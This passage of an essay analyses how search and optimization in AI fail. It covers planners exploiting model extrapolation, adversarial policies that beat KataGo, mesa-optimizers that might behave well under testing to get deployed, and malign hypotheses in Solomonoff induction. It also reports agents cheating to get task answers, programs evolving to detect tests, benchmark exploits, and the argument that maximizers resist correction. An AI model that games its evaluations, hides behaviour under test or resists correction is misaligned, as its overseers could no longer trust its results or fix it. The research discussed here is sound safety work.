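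The world model is still a fitted function, and the planner chooses which of its predictions to rely on. Suppose a robot can drive at any speed v from 0 to 10, and the true value of driving at that speed is 10v − v². The value peaks at 25 when v = 5 and falls back to 0 at v = 10. The training data cover speeds from 0 to 3. The model fits them almost perfectly, then continues in a straight line, as ReLU networks do. At v = 3 the value is 21 and the slope is 4, so the model predicts 21 + 4 × 7 = 49 at v = 10.

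The planner therefore picks v = 10 and gets 0, the lowest value available. A robot that chose its speed at random would average about 16.7. The model was accurate everywhere anyone had tested it, but the planner picked a speed where the model was wrong, because searching for the highest predicted value favors speeds whose value the model overestimates.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a similar result about choosing treatments. It constructs a case where a model is accurate and well calibrated on data from a randomized experiment, yet the treatment it rates highest achieves nothing. Optimizing moves the decision to a region where data are sparse, so the model's average accuracy is weak evidence of its accuracy there.

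Replanning helps only if the robot survives its first mistake. After driving at v = 10 once and getting 0, the robot can add that observation to its data and choose better next time. LeCun's fixed safety costs have a similar weakness because they apply to the situation the model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts that nobody will step into the road, even a very large cost for hitting someone won't change the plan.

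### Attacks on Go programs

Go suits planning much better, because its rules are an exact world model. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines search with fitted judgments of moves and positions, as AlphaGo does.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. They stopped this completely with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained another attacker against the repaired version. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then surrounded and captured it. This attacker loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by playing well.

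KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested versions trained this way and tried two other defenses. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. The other replaced its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer. New attackers beat all three. The table also includes a result from FAR.AI's summary of this work, *Beyond the Board*:

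| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ring | none | 100% |
| 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on the attack | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with more such training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
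| After nine rounds | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

More search made each attack less effective. When the December 2023 version searched 16 times as many positions, the ring attacker's win rate fell from 65 to 27 percent, so search partly corrected the network's mistakes. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports similar evidence from a card game. Two agents that were about equally strong against each other differed by 28 percentage points against attackers trained to beat them. The researchers attribute the difference to search, but they trained only one attacker per agent.

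Even so, searching 4,096 positions per move is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human, and the 2022 version still lost almost every game to the attacker. An exact world model and extensive search didn't make up for a network that misjudged one type of position. The danger in this case came from the attacker's search, which looked for inputs where a fitted function fails.

A later defense appears more effective. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers and cut the attack's success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. But they measured this on 24 games supplied by the original attackers, and didn't train a new attacker against their network. A new attacker might do better. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo's retrained version never lost to the original attacker, but that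 the attacker won 92 percent of games after further training.

### Programs that pursue their own objectives

In these cases the search returned a bad design or a bad move. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the possibility that a search over programs could instead return a program that runs its own search for something other than what the designers wanted. They called such a program a mesa-optimizer.

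The argument has three steps. First, programs that search can be short. A table of the best routes between every pair of 1,000 towns needs about a million entries, while a road map and a few lines of code can produce the same routes, so a preference for short programs favors the one that searches. Second, the outer search scores only behavior. If "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same score on every test, those scores can't favor a program that plans to get the coin over one that plans to go right. The third step is the most worrying: a program that could model its own selection, and whose objective extended beyond that selection, might behave well during testing in order to be deployed.

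Programs can come to behave differently under test without having any objective. In an anecdote collected by Lehman and colleagues, Charles Ofria was working with small self-copying programs and wanted to prevent mutations that made them copy themselves faster. He paused the system after each mutation, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The programs evolved to detect the test's inputs and stop copying in response.

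Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. The programs evolved to use the faster method only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing the test. This is good evidence that selection can produce test-dependent behavior. It doesn't tell us about internal objectives, because the programs could behave this way without representing a goal.

One reply to Hubinger and colleagues is that people can read a program that a search has found. A person can see, for example, that a two-step solution to a grid puzzle contains no hidden planner. This reply is convincing for small programs in restricted languages but gets weaker as programs grow, and AlphaEvolve's programs can be more than 1,000 lines long. Another reply is that the argument isn't specific to explicit search over programs. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with neural networks, which gradient descent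 selects and nobody can read. A system that returns readable code still has the problem, but it seems safer than a network in this respect because people can inspect the code.

### Hypotheses that predict well in order to mislead

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a worry in 2016 about Solomonoff's mixture of all computable hypotheses. Some short programs describe whole universes with simple physical laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of them. Those beings could work out that learners elsewhere use the mixture to make important decisions. They could then make some easily described part of their universe display correct predictions of what such a learner will see, and switch to false ones whenever they chose.

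Such a hypothesis might get a high prior weight. The true hypothesis has to describe our physics and also specify which sensor in our universe produces the readings the learner is predicting. The beings would choose a sensor worth influencing, and Christiano argues that this could make their hypothesis shorter to describe overall. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits and the hostile one takes 990, the hostile one starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight. Both predict equally well until the switch, so data from before the switch doesn't change that ratio.

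The learner would then be about 99.9 percent confident in the false prediction. The mistake would eliminate the hostile hypothesis's weight, but other hypotheses could cause similar mistakes at later dates. If the true source is deterministic, Solomonoff's bound limits these mistakes to at most about 100, because the mixture can lose at most 1,000 bits in total and loses about 10 on each mistake this confident. That limit offers little protection if one mistake is enough to cause a disaster.

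Critics can question nearly every step, including whether such beings would exist, whether they would care, and whether they could predict our world in enough detail. The most practical objection is that nobody can run the mixture. A learner with limited computing time would exclude programs that have to simulate a universe before predicting anything. An agent like Cohen and Hutter's, which defers to a mentor when its models' worst cases are bad enough, would also have some protection, as long as the true hypothesis stayed among those it considers. No experiment bears directly on the argument. The argument is a reason to doubt that the ideal learner would be safe, but it provides very little evidence about the program searches people run today.

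### Maximizers and imitators

A network that imitates people tends to produce plans that a person might produce, at least on familiar tasks. An explicit maximizer instead searches for the plan with the highest score, however strange, so a small mistake in the goal can have a large effect. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that when a goal leaves something out, an optimizer will often push that thing to an extreme if doing so gains anything at all. For example, if a car's goal counts travel time but not comfort, the planner will brake as hard as the tires allow to save one second.

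This makes an explicit maximizer with a slightly wrong goal look more dangerous than an imitator, and the better it searches, the more dangerous it looks. But developers also train current networks by reinforcement learning to earn high scores, so the comparison favors those networks less than it seems to. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's report as cited by Kang and Kim, most of the agents had already obtained the answers to their assigned tasks by cheating. These agents were trained networks without a written-out goal or an explicit planner. The important difference may therefore be between imitating and maximizing, rather than between networks and explicit programs.

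Defenders of explicit goals answer that people can read and correct these goals. If a car brakes too hard, an engineer can add a term for comfort, whereas nobody knows which of a network's billions of parameters to change. The history of evolved programs supports this, since GenProg's users eventually stopped its tricks by changing the scoring or forbidding certain behavior.

Someone who can read a goal may still not know what will maximize it. Anyone could read the scheduling evaluator's code, and researchers had already used it to compare systems, but the missing check was found only when Oved and colleagues ran 40 searches. A goal may also refer to things that a network has to recognize, such as pedestrians, and reading the goal then doesn't show how the network will apply it. Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable maximizer would tend to resist correction, because replacing its goal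 would make the present goal less likely to be achieved.

### Searching less and estimating cautiously

If the trouble comes from choosing the best-looking plan, one remedy is to choose a merely good one. In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a quantilizer, which starts from a trusted source of plans, such as those a person might suggest, and picks at random from the best-scoring 1 percent. The quantilizer is then at most 100 times as likely to pick any given plan as the trusted source is to produce it.

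With the simulator bug that affects one plan in 10,000, the chance of picking an affected plan is therefore at most 1 percent, whereas a search for the best of a million plans picks one almost every time. But when there are no bugs, picking from the top 1 percent gives worse plans on average. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a plan from the top 1 percent has an average true value of about 1.9, compared with about 3.4 for the best-looking of a million.

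The protection also weakens with repetition. At a 1 percent risk per choice, the chance of at least one bad plan in 100 independent choices is about 63 percent. If the trusted source is a network trained to imitate people, the guarantee also depends on a fitted function.

The other remedy is to lower the least reliable estimates. The robot's planner could subtract 10 points for each unit of speed above 3, the highest speed in its data. It would then choose v = 3 and get 21, which is less than the best possible 25 but far more than 0. Cohen and Hutter's agent similarly judges each plan by its worst plausible outcome.

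This works for the robot because a single number measures how far a speed is from the data. In higher dimensions it is harder to tell where a model is unreliable, as Rocha and colleagues found when distance from the data was misleading. A penalty that is too small leaves some overestimates for the planner to find, and one that is too large stops the agent from doing anything new. Researchers can also combine the remedies by searching less and testing the winner with a second evaluator written by someone else, so that the two evaluators are less likely to share a gap.

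### How these failures compare with extrapolation failures

Exploits of evaluators are common in program search, though the available figures count different things. *PassNet* reports some form of exploitation in 29 to 50 percent of leading models' submissions to its benchmark. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports that a similar benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, rejected 14.5 percent of its own agents' submissions as cheating. These rates include only detected exploits.

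Extrapolation failures have no comparable general rate, because their frequency depends on how often a system meets unfamiliar inputs. Nobody seems to have counted both kinds of failure on the same task, so the figures support the claim that search often finds flaws in an evaluator, but not that search fails more often than a fitted function would.

In theory, search should fail more severely than a fitted function. A fitted function may be off by a little or a lot on an unfamiliar input, while a strong search selects the cases where the scorer is most wrong in one direction. The robot did worse than chance for that reason. The recorded damage is mostly wasted computing time and false results, but one would expect that from searches run on benchmarks. There is little evidence about explicit planners with real power over the world.

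Some exploits are much easier to detect than an ordinary extrapolation failure. A score that suddenly quadruples is suspicious, and a person can read the winning program and see that it schedules only three transactions. A network that extrapolates wrongly, by contrast, may give a plausible answer with high confidence.

Exploits that yield smaller gains are harder to notice because they look like ordinary progress. In the same scheduling study, another system's best program dropped about 45 of the 300 transactions and scored only 13 percent above the legitimate one. The caching rules that a language model wrote in *Vulcan* (2025) seemed to beat a simple baseline by 3 to 5.1 percent, partly because they under-reported how much memory they used. Developers also can't rule out such exploits by searching for them and finding none. Kang and Kim prove that no method of proposing candidates, however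 good, makes a failed search conclusive for every program.
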